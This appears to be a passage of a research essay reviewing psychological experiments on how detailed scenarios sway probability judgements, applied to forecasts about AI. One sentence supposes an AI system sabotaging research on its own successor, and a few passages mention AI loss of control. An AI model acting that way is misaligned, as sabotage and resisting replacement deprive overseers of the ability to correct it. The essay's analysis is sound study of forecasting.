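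Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), because every case in which both happen is also a case in which B happens. People who judge the combination more probable commit the *conjunction fallacy*.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that adding a detail can make a description seem more probable. It describes a fictional woman called Linda, who is bright and outspoken and was active in political causes as a student. The researchers asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Linda does not resemble a typical bank teller, and mentioning feminism makes the option fit her better. The students apparently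 judged probability by this fit, which psychologists call *representativeness*. When the researchers left out the character sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone avoided the error.

One objection is that the students may have understood "probable" to mean something like "plausible", as people did in the British planning exercise described earlier. The longer description of Linda arguably is more plausible. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman ran a version that avoided the word. Students could bet on one of several sequences of colours from rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and win $25 if theirs came up. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the start, so it could never win unless the shorter one did too. Among the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence, which a misunderstanding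 of "probable" can't explain. They presumably chose it because its mix of colours looked more like the die.

The extra detail in a scenario usually supplies a cause. In April 1982, the researchers asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for a flood from any cause and 3.1% for a flood caused by the earthquake.

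Professional forecasters made the same mistake at a congress in Istanbul that July. Many of the 115 participants had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average was 0.14%. A second group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. Both averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

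Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is if its cause occurs than how likely both are to occur. A break in relations would be quite likely after an invasion of Poland, and that high probability raises the estimate that both will happen. If so, the forecasters were partly giving a conditional forecast when they had been asked for an unconditional one.

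The effect was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption. The average estimate rose from 0.22% to 0.36% when the question also mentioned a dramatic increase in oil prices. The researchers guess that a fall in oil use already makes people think of high prices, so the scenario added little. If so, a scenario should have most influence when its cause is plausible but not obvious. Many AI scenarios have causes like this. For example, few readers will have thought of an AI system that sabotages the research on its own successor.

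A different wording can prevent many of these errors. When students estimated what percentage of men in a British Columbia health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they were asked instead how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. The rate fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Writers of AI scenarios could similarly ask readers to imagine 100 possible futures and count those in which the scenario comes true, though possible futures, unlike the men, cannot be surveyed.

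The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* applied the finding to futurists, and asked readers how many details their favourite one adds to a prediction. Counting details is a fair way to judge how likely a whole story is, but it's much less useful for judging how likely the ending is. In the five-step example, the treaty could come about in some other way. Suppose it still has a 20% chance if any of the first four steps fails, which happens 59% of the time. The total chance of a treaty is then 33% + 0.59 × 20%, or about 45%. So a critic who shows that a detailed AI scenario is very unlikely to happen exactly as written hasn't shown that its outcome is unlikely.

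### Picturing and explaining an outcome

People also judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman named this the *availability heuristic* and studied it in experiments with 877 people. It is often sensible, because common things are generally easier to recall, but it goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. In a 1983 paper, they asked some students how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and asked others how many would have "n" as their second-last letter. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7, although every word ending in "ing" also has "n" as its second-last letter.

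People can imagine a future event even when they have no past examples of it to recall. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on how this affects forecasts. In the first, run before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory. In the second, 93 students imagined a champion college football team having either a good season or a bad one. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it did not change their predictions of the team's record. In both experiments, students who also had to explain the imagined result made much the same forecasts as those who only imagined it.

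The effect can extend to behaviour. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, describe an earlier study in which homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance.

Koehler offers a different explanation in a review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). To imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it fits what they know. As they do this, they frame the problem around that outcome, interpret evidence in light of it and let it guide their search for more evidence, so they give the alternatives less attention. In Koehler's view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it.

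If ease of imagination explains the effect, a dry AI scenario should have less effect than a vivid one, but if Koehler is right, assuming that a scenario is true could be enough, even when the scenario is a spreadsheet. An economist who spends a week working out tax revenues in a world where AI does half of all office work has to assume that world, and may come to think it more likely without ever picturing it.

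Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely if it is hard to imagine. Sherman and colleagues asked people to imagine a disease whose symptoms were either easy or hard to picture, and found that the disease came to seem less likely when it was hard to imagine. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes a similar effect in mock jurors, who considered a defendant's claim that his DNA matched the crime scene sample by coincidence. The results suggested that jurors gave this claim less weight when they found it hard to imagine other people whose DNA would match.

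A scenario about AI could therefore make an outcome seem more likely or, if the scenario is vague or exotic, less likely. Most readers can easily picture a stock market crash or an office full of empty desks. They may struggle to picture machines taking control from governments by means that no human has thought of, and a reader who tries and fails may come away less worried than before, even if the danger is real.

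### Splitting an event into parts

Tversky and Koehler proposed a theory of how the wording of an event affects its judged probability in *Support Theory* (1994). People, they argue, assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

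s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

*Unpacking* a description means listing some of the possibilities it includes. This usually increases support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten or draws their attention to ones they already knew. Suppose a reader gives "a disaster caused by AI" a support of 1 and "no disaster" a support of 4. The reader's judged probability of disaster is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If a scenario writer splits the disaster into a cyberattack, a man-made epidemic and a loss of control, and the reader gives each a support of 0.6, their total support is 1.8. The judged probability rises to 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 4), or 31%, although the event is the same.

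Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same effect in doctors. They described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis and two more diagnoses before "none of the above". The last four options on this list cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list, but together they received 69%.

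The error grows when each person sees only one possibility. In another experiment, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack. Each judged the probability of one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

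Exactly one of these must happen, so the figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. Something similar could happen if four newspapers each covered a different one of the OECD's four AI scenarios. Each paper's readers might think their estimate for the scenario they read about was reasonable, but the four estimates could add up to far more than 100%.

This doesn't happen when there are only two possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students how likely the same patient was to survive his time in hospital, and another how likely he was to die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. Being asked about an outcome didn't by itself inflate its judged probability. The inflation occurred when the question named one specific possibility and left several competing ones unnamed.

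The doctors may have assumed that nobody would ask about an outcome unless it was fairly likely. The researchers accept that this could have contributed, but point out that the Tel Aviv physicians knew colleagues were judging other outcomes. Tversky and Koehler had also tested the idea by asking people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The estimates still added up to more than 100%, even though nobody could take a telephone number as a hint. A published scenario, however, may be a real hint. A reader who learns that a group of AI researchers spent months on one future can reasonably infer that they take it seriously. Part of the increase in that reader's estimate is then a response to evidence, though the evidence is weak if the group chose the scenario for its severity or variety.

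Unpacking an event into examples doesn't always make people judge it more likely. In a study of category descriptions co-written by Wisniewski, people who saw an event unpacked into an untypical example judged it less likely than people who saw the plain description, contrary to support theory. Similarly, when an author illustrates a general danger from AI with a bizarre example, readers may reject the danger along with the example.

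Support theory suggests why a base case is at a disadvantage. Authors often describe an alternative scenario event by event but sum up the base case in a phrase such as "progress continues at its current pace", which covers many possible futures without describing any. *Support Theory* reports that breaking the alternative to an event into specific possibilities lowers the event's judged probability. Authors can therefore counter the effect by describing several ordinary ways the base case could come about, in as much detail as the dramatic scenario. Redelmeier and colleagues likewise advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail.

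### The pull towards equal shares

The number of options on a list also affects the probabilities people give. If people know nothing about K possibilities, they may as well give each a probability of 1/K. The abstract of *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* credits Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) with evidence that people lean towards these equal shares even when they do know something. Their answers then depend on how someone has divided up the possibilities, which psychologists call *partition dependence*. When people in the *Partition priming* experiments gave a range instead of a single number, its upper and lower limits also depended on the list.

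*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* presents a model in which each answer is a mixture of the person's actual support for an event and an equal share of the probability for every option. Suppose a reader would, after careful thought, give 70% to slow AI progress, 20% to moderate progress and 10% to fast progress. If the equal share makes up 30% of the mixture, the reader's answer for fast progress is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 33.3%, or 17%. The last column of the table shows the effect of splitting the fast scenario into two versions, one with a good ending and one with a bad one. All these numbers are invented.

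| Scenario | Considered view | Three scenarios listed | Fast scenario split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70% | 59% | 56.5% |
| Moderate | 20% | 24% | 21.5% |
| Fast | 10% | 17% | 22% for both versions |

The reader's probability of fast progress has more than doubled, though nothing has happened to justify the change. The most likely scenario loses the most probability, so if the authors have a base case, readers will usually end up giving it too little. A reader who ended up giving every scenario the same probability would in effect be calculating probabilities by counting scenarios, the mistake that GO-Science's first set encourages.

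The Stanford doctors' answers look like a case of this. They gave gastroenteritis 31% on the list of three options and 16% on the list of six, close to a third and a sixth. But medical knowledge evidently mattered too, because ectopic pregnancy got only about 19% on the short list, if the averages add up to 100%. The experiment also can't separate partition dependence from unpacking, because the longer list both reminded the doctors of other diagnoses and changed the number of options. Sets of scenarios do both as well, and researchers who survey AI experts have to deal with both effects, as the section on expert panels describes.

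### When a vivid scenario corrects an error

A vivid scenario may also correct a mistake, if people had been neglecting the possibility it describes. The Stanford doctors may well have given better answers with the longer list, since appendicitis is an obvious possibility when a young woman has pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking to make doctors less overconfident in a favourite diagnosis.

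Naming specific possibilities can change decisions as well. The same researchers gave 148 medical students the same description of a patient with fever and a headache, who had lupus and had taken steroids for years. Some students read that she might have sinusitis, while others read a list of five possible diagnoses that also included an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain. In the first group, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% in the second. The patient was fictional, so the experiment can't show whether the extra scans would have been worthwhile.

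During the coronavirus pandemic, Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues (2021) combined facts about the risks with an exercise in which people imagined the consequences. According to MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, an account from the psychologists' own laboratory, this made people's perception of the risks more accurate. The researchers could supply those facts because the virus was already spreading, but writers who ask readers to imagine a loss of control over AI in 2030 have no comparable data to give them.

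Tversky and Kahneman wrote that scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. But they objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

Their experiment with the forecasters in Istanbul is consistent with the scenario either distorting judgement or improving it. The average estimates were 0.14% for a break in relations and 0.47% for an invasion of Poland followed by a break. They can't both be right, because a break must be at least as probable as an invasion and a break together. But the estimates came from different groups, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps the second group overrated a good story, and its figure should be lower. Or perhaps the first group never thought of Poland, and the scenario would have corrected an estimate that was too low. Neither event happened in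 1983, but this does little to show which group was closer, because both had thought the events very unlikely.

The Tel Aviv experiment is more informative because the physicians' estimates can be compared with frequencies in the medical literature. All four groups gave probabilities higher than those frequencies. Focusing on a single outcome led these experts to overestimate its probability. Readers of AI scenarios won't necessarily do the same, since doctors see many heart attacks and were unlikely to have forgotten that patients can die of them. The case for vivid scenarios is strongest when they describe possibilities that people have never considered.

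A reader's starting point therefore matters as much as the scenario. Suppose the best available evidence supports a 10% chance of some AI disaster. A reader who goes from 2% to 8% after reading a vivid story ends up closer to 10%, but one who goes from 8% to 25% ends up further away. A rise brings readers closer to the right figure only if the midpoint between their old and new estimates is below that figure. Psychological theory usually predicts that the estimate will rise, but it can't be used to work out where a given reader started or how far the estimate will move. Nor can it supply the right figure for an event that has never happened. Those gaps call for experiments like those Philip Tetlock ran with political experts.

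## Experiments with forecasters who are given scenarios

Researchers have tested scenarios on business students, political experts, transport planners and people filling in their tax returns. Participants forecast things like phone sales, the murder rate in Chicago or the day they would finish an assignment. None of these experiments is about AI, so the results apply to AI forecasting only by analogy. But in several experiments the researchers knew or later learned the right answer, which isn't yet possible for a forecast about AI in 2030.

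### A sales chart and two scenarios

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, studied 68 business students taking a forecasting course at Bilkent University. The students saw charts of the past 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets, then forecast demand in week 21. They also said how confident they were that demand would fall within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units of each product to make in a factory that could make 750 in total.

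The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups. One group of 23 saw only the charts. The other 45 students also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, mildly worded for 23 of them and strongly worded for 22. For one phone, the optimistic scenario mentioned good reviews and a helpful economy, and the pessimistic scenario mentioned a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

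The researchers had generated the charts with a formula that kept expected demand at 125 units and added random noise to each week's figure. The best forecast was therefore 125 for every product, regardless of the scenarios.

| Forecaster | Average distance from 125 |
|---|---|
| Commercial forecasting software | 10.7 units |
| Students with charts only | 16.9 units |
| Students with mild scenarios | 24.3 units |
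| Students with strong scenarios | 23.4 units |

The scenarios increased the students' errors by about 40%. People who forecast from charts tend to give the latest figure too much weight, and the scenarios made the students give it even more. They didn't make the forecasts more optimistic or pessimistic overall. In the charts with little noise, a final figure 10 units above the average should not have raised the forecasts at all, because the difference was only noise. It raised them by about 10.6 units for students without scenarios and about 15.2 for students with scenarios.

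The researchers think that students believed whichever scenario matched the final figure and discounted the other. Demand for the phone with the supplier dispute fell from 123 to 99 in the last week. The fall was random, but the dispute seemed to explain it, and good reviews would have seemed to explain a rise just as well. The researchers inferred this from the pattern of errors, because every student given scenarios had read both.

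The poor forecasts led to poor production plans. The best possible plan would have sold 696 units on average. Students without scenarios made plans that would have sold 665, compared with 628 for students given mild scenarios and 643 for those given strong ones. Most students in every group also left some of the factory's capacity unused. When the researchers substituted the software's forecasts and made every plan use the full capacity, the three groups no longer differed significantly.

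The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. A student who correctly forecast 125 should have put the chance of being within 5% at about 38% for the low-noise charts and about 20% for the high-noise ones. But in all three groups, the students' answers implied that demand varied far less than it did. *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use*, a set of conference slides by Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2020), lists reduced overconfidence among the study's findings, but the published figures don't support this.

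Both groups of students nevertheless gave the scenarios an average rating of more than 4, on a scale from 1 to 5, for usefulness in making forecasts. People's opinion of a scenario exercise is therefore weak evidence that it helped them.

The experiment was a hard test for scenarios because its scenarios contained no real information. If a real supplier threatened to stop deliveries, a forecaster would be right to expect lower sales. The past also predicted the future perfectly in these charts, whereas Wack recommended scenarios for times when the past is about to stop being a good guide. The researchers deliberately left out a middle scenario, so the experiment can't show what happens to a base case when readers see it between two extremes.

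### Seeing the opposite scenario

Forecasters can also misjudge what a scenario implies if they have just read a different one. Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting when assessing the implications of worst- and best-case scenarios*. In two experiments, people forecast product demand and a stock market index, assuming either a best or a worst case. Some had read only that scenario, while others had also read its opposite.

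People who had read both scenarios made higher forecasts for the best case and lower ones for the worst case than people who had read only one, and they were more confident in their forecasts. The second scenario should have made no difference. If a forecaster assumes that the worst case has happened, the best case has not, so it has no bearing on the answer.

In an invented example, an analyst who reads only a worst case might think sales would fall to 80 units, while one who also reads the best case might think they would fall to 70. The second analyst's range of possible outcomes is wider, which may be an improvement, since most people's ranges are too narrow. The extra confidence is harder to defend, because the best case gives the analyst no new information about the worst one. The experiments asked for conditional forecasts, so they don't show whether reading an opposite scenario makes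 the worst case seem more probable.

Önkal and colleagues then studied how people use a single scenario. They gave 118 people 18 sales charts, each with a statistical forecast and either an optimistic or a pessimistic scenario. Participants' forecasts varied significantly with the scenario's outlook and with how strongly it was worded. Participants then worked in pairs in which one person had read optimistic scenarios and the other pessimistic ones. The effect of a strongly optimistic scenario on a pair's agreed forecast depended on how strongly worded the partner's pessimistic scenario was.

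The strength of the wording had made no significant difference to the 45 Bilkent students who read scenarios. This may be because each student read two opposing scenarios of equal strength, while these participants at first read only one. If so, strong wording matters most for people who read a scenario by itself, as most readers of a newspaper article about AI do.

### Political experts who took every future seriously

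Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes similar exercises with experts who studied politics for a living. They estimated the probabilities of a set of possible futures, such as those for Canada, where Quebec might have voted to leave. When they imagined in detail how each future could come about, they gave substantial probabilities to more of them, and the probabilities added up to more than one, as support theory predicts.

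The inflation was greater among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many different ideas, than among hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Elsewhere in the book, the foxes forecast better. Their willingness to consider alternatives usually helped them, but in the scenario exercises it led them to believe too many stories at once.

Imagining scenarios in detail can lower the probability of the base case, as an invented example shows. An expert gives 60% to a country staying together (the base case), 25% to a negotiated break-up and 15% to a violent one. After imagining each in detail, the expert still gives 60% to the base case but raises the others to 40% and 30%, for a total of 130%. If the expert then scales everything down to add up to 100%, the base case drops to 46%. Requiring people to divide exactly 100% among the scenarios corrects the totals but doesn't undo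 the effect of imagining them.

### Predicting one's own deadlines

All these participants forecast events they had little or no control over. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) instead asked people when they would finish a task of their own. People are usually too optimistic about this. The researchers found that people disregard pessimistic scenarios when making these predictions, so writing one may not make them less optimistic.

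In the first of five experiments, 78 students picked an assignment due within three weeks and wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario of how they would complete it. The realistic scenarios were much more like the best cases than the worst ones. All the students then predicted when they would really finish. The three groups gave similar predictions, averaging 1.35 days before the deadline, but on average the students finished almost exactly at the deadline.

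In the third experiment, one group of students wrote both a best case and a worst case, and another group wrote neither. The two groups' predictions again did not differ significantly. In the best cases, the students finished about three days early, and in the worst cases, 0.4 days early. They actually finished about 0.7 days early, so their worst cases would have been more accurate predictions than the ones they made.

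The students tended to find pessimistic scenarios implausible, which might explain why they ignored them. To check, the researchers asked 98 students who were about to file tax returns to write a scenario that was either optimistic or pessimistic, and either plausible or implausible. Those who wrote a plausible optimistic scenario expected to finish earlier than those who wrote an implausible optimistic one. But for pessimistic scenarios, plausibility made no significant difference.

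In the fifth experiment, 98 other students read these scenarios and predicted when the writers had actually finished. Students who read an optimistic scenario predicted 21.6 days before the tax deadline on average, and those who read a pessimistic one predicted 6.4 days. Both groups had also read the instructions, so they knew the writer had been told which kind of story to write and which date to put in it. In the cases the researchers could check, readers of optimistic scenarios predicted dates about nine days too early, and readers of pessimistic scenarios predicted dates about seven days too late.

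Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that the writers were motivated to dismiss bad news because they wanted to finish early, while the readers had no such motive. Other explanations are possible, since the writers also knew more about their own habits, and many probably believed they could overcome any problem they had imagined.

Most people who read a published AI scenario are more like the readers in the fifth experiment, because they did not write it and can't do much about the outcome. They may treat the scenario as evidence about what will happen even if they know it was chosen for its severity. The head of a company predicting when its own product will be ready is more like the taxpayers, and may write a careful worst case without changing the predicted date.

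### Do several scenarios make people less confident?

A main argument for scenarios is that considering several futures makes people less sure of any one forecast. Experiments testing this have had mixed results. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) describe two of them in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*.

In an experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), psychology undergraduates forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Those who used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. In an earlier experiment, Schnaars and Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios along with sales data. These scenarios also made people more confident in their forecasts, but the forecasts were no more accurate.

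In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) found the opposite with MBA students who made forecasts about strategic issues of their own choice, such as profit margins or market share. The students gave a range around each forecast, and the ranges widened after they used scenarios. Since forecasters typically give ranges that are too narrow, this was probably an improvement. But there was no control group, so the ranges might have widened because the students had spent longer thinking about the problem. According to Newby-Clark and colleagues, Schoemaker's scenarios had no effect on accuracy.

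Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed that people's confidence rose in studies that gave them finished scenarios and fell in studies that had them write their own. People may find their own alternatives more plausible and relevant. A finished scenario can also seem like expert advice, and people often become more confident when they get more information, even if it is of little use.

Phadnis and colleagues suggest two other explanations for the conflict between Schoemaker's study and Kuhn and Sniezek's. Only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, and Schoemaker's students knew more about their subject. Any of these differences could have produced the conflict, and finding out which did would require an experiment that varied them one at a time.

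### Better decisions without better forecasts

Some researchers have studied decisions instead. People show *framing bias* when they choose differently depending on how the same options are worded, for example preferring surgery with a 90% survival rate to surgery with a 10% death rate. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, a study of 252 graduate management students, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved the quality of the students' decisions more than traditional planning tools did.

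The reduction in framing bias is the stronger of the two results. For the other, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions. The students at Bilkent had also thought that their scenarios were helping. But less framing bias doesn't mean that someone can predict the future better. A manager could make the same choice under both wordings and be equally wrong about demand each time.

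Unusually, Phadnis and colleagues studied experts with a real decision to inform. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which were choosing what freight infrastructure to invest in over the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, while keeping the mix of organisations similar across scenarios.

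The experts first said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. Over the next few days they read a long description of their scenario. At the workshop they watched a video about it, discussed it with their group, and divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that future. They could also veto wasteful ones. They then answered the original questions again. In the afternoon everyone saw all the scenarios, discussed which investments would be useful in most of them, and then answered the questions a final time.

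The scenarios changed many judgements but not average confidence. At a workshop for an ocean port, about 70% of judgements had changed by the end of the day, yet average confidence was 81% both before and after. At a state transport department, 55% of judgements had changed, again without a significant shift in confidence. Some experts became more confident and others less, so the averages don't show how much individuals' confidence changed.

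The morning session shows that a single scenario can influence a judgement that is supposed to cover every possible future. The questionnaire asked what the agency should do over 30 years, not what it should do if the scenario came true. When port experts changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes were in favour of it, compared with 47% of changes overall. When the investment was wasteful in their scenario, 69% of the changes were against it.

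The experts tended to move towards investments that suited the scenario they had spent the morning considering, although more than a third of the changes for useful investments went the other way. The group's votes determined which investments counted as useful, so the experts may partly have been staying consistent with opinions they had just given in public. Those who had been completely certain beforehand were only about half as likely as average to change their minds.

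The most favourable result came from the third workshop, at a federal agency, where 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 types of infrastructure. The options ranged from building specific projects, the least flexible, to setting aside money and deciding later, the most flexible. The experts picked the least flexible option 65% of the time before they used the scenarios and 50% of the time afterwards. The second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23% of choices.

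A flexible plan is sensible when people disagree about the future, and they can choose one without knowing which scenario is most likely. But flexibility has drawbacks, such as delay, and nobody will know for decades whether the experts were right to want more of it. None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. The experts might have changed their minds after a day of talking to each other, even without scenarios.

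### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in who produced the scenarios, what the researchers compared them with, and what they measured.

| Experiment | Source of the scenarios | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for phones and tablets | Researchers | Students without scenarios | Larger errors, overconfidence unchanged |
| Best and worst cases | Researchers | People who saw one scenario | More extreme and more confident conditional forecasts |
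| Political futures | Experts imagined them in detail | Estimates without the exercise | Probabilities added up to more than 100% |
| Own assignments | Participants | Other scenarios, or none | Predictions unchanged and still too optimistic |
| Other people's tax returns | Other students | Readers of the opposite scenario | Predictions followed the scenario |
| Long-range social forecasts | Researchers | Students without scenarios | Higher confidence |
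| MBA students' strategic issues | Participants | The same students beforehand | Wider ranges |
| Management decisions | Scenario planning process | Traditional planning tools | Less framing bias |
| Freight investments | Researchers | The same experts beforehand | Average confidence unchanged, more flexible choices |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different outcomes, as listed in the last column. The clearest harm is to the accuracy of forecasts, while the benefits are wider ranges, more consistent choices and more flexible plans. The same person can show both the harm and the benefits. For example, a planner who reads two scenarios might forecast next year's demand less accurately and still choose a factory that is easier to convert. The favourable studies don't show that scenarios made anyone's forecasts more accurate.

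How useful scenarios are also depends on the problem. They had little to offer the students at Bilkent, because the charts contained everything the students needed and the stories could only distract them. Freight planners looking 30 years ahead can't learn from a chart whether a new technology will move factories closer to customers. AI forecasters have good data on some trends, such as how long a task AI systems can complete, but hardly any on how governments will react to much more capable systems. The experiments suggest that scenarios are more likely to do harm when people use them to adjust forecasts of trends with good data.

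What people do with a scenario also matters. The freight experts spent a day on their scenarios, compared them with other groups' and applied them to a list of decisions, while the people who predicted strangers' tax returns only read one story. If the format explains part of the difference in results, we can learn little from the workshops about people who only read an AI scenario online.

A third difference is the comparison group. Schoemaker's study and the freight workshops compared the same people's answers before and after an exercise, so anything else that happened in between could have caused the change. The demand experiment compared randomly assigned groups who did the same task at the same stage. Its evidence of harm is therefore stronger than most of the evidence of benefit, though it is a single experiment with 68 students.

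### What reviews of scenario planning conclude

*Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, a review of the management literature on scenario planning, lists claims that the method improves learning, helps organisations make sense of change, corrects biases, challenges prevailing ideas and produces better strategic options. Reviews of how well researchers have tested such claims are much less positive.

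*Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) reports that most publications explain how to do scenario planning and assert that it works, but rarely use a robust or standard method to show how its recommended features produce results. A technical report by the European Environment Agency drew on 52 pieces of research that evaluate scenarios, but said there was too little such research. It warns that well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if their information is irrelevant, the people who matter don't support them, or they have no proper place in the organisation that is supposed to use them.

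Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature for experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, and found only three: Schoemaker's, Kuhn and Sniezek's, and Meissner and Wulf's. All three used students as participants. They also found a field study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits. But successful companies may have more time and money for scenario planning, so the study can't show which caused the other. In 2004 Schoemaker, one of the method's best-known advocates, described the evidence for its usefulness as anecdotal.

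Better evidence is hard to get because consultants run scenario exercises differently and companies seldom publish what they did. A company's later success also depends on many things besides its planning. Shell's, for example, depended on the oil embargo. Phadnis and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how scenarios affect people's judgement. They would also like to know how long any effect lasts, which their one-day workshops could not show.

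In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues argue for controlled experiments and say that the coronavirus pandemic made the need for evidence more pressing. In their reply to critics, *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science: A reply* (2023), Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues mention that the project behind the paper had included three such experiments, as many as Phadnis and colleagues had found in the whole literature.

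## Survey experiments on public responses to AI futures

The experiments with forecasters were about phone sales, deadlines and freight. Other researchers have shown members of the public short texts about the future of AI and asked for their views minutes later. These texts are much shorter than a full scenario, often just a few headlines, and nobody yet knows the right answer to most of the questions. But the experiments are about AI, and some had thousands of participants.

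The experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. *Judged probability* is how likely people think an event is, and *worry* is how much it troubles them. *Priorities* are how they rank it against other risks, and *policy support* is what they want governments to do about it. These can change separately. A nurse who reads a warning might decide that AI is more likely to take over her job, yet worry no more than before because she retires next year. She might also oppose limits on automation because her hospital is short of staff. Only judged probability directly measures whether a text has changed someone's forecast.

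### Telling people when AI will take their jobs

Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the date in a prediction about AI affects how people react to it. In March 2024, they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how worried they were about job loss, and rated policies such as universal basic income, job retraining and limits on automation.

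Earlier dates generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for any of these policies, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, their members were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy views were no different. They also didn't meaningfully change their estimates of when jobs would disappear, according to UC Merced's news article about the study, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

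Only the group that read the date 2060 was significantly more worried about job loss than the control group. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found this date more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. But this is weak evidence that distant dates are more worrying, because a significant difference from the control group doesn't imply a significant difference from the other two date groups. According to one passage in the news article, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which conflicts with the abstract.

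If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). The experiment would therefore probably have detected a large effect of the date, but could easily have missed a small one.

The texts gave an expert forecast rather than a story, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of an AI scenario's date than about the effect of its plot. It suggests that setting a story in 2027 rather than 2035 won't by itself alarm the public much more. The results might be different today, because people now have more reason to take early dates seriously. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American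 worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction diverts attention from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested it in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third experiments recruited Americans, and the second recruited equal numbers of Americans and Britons.

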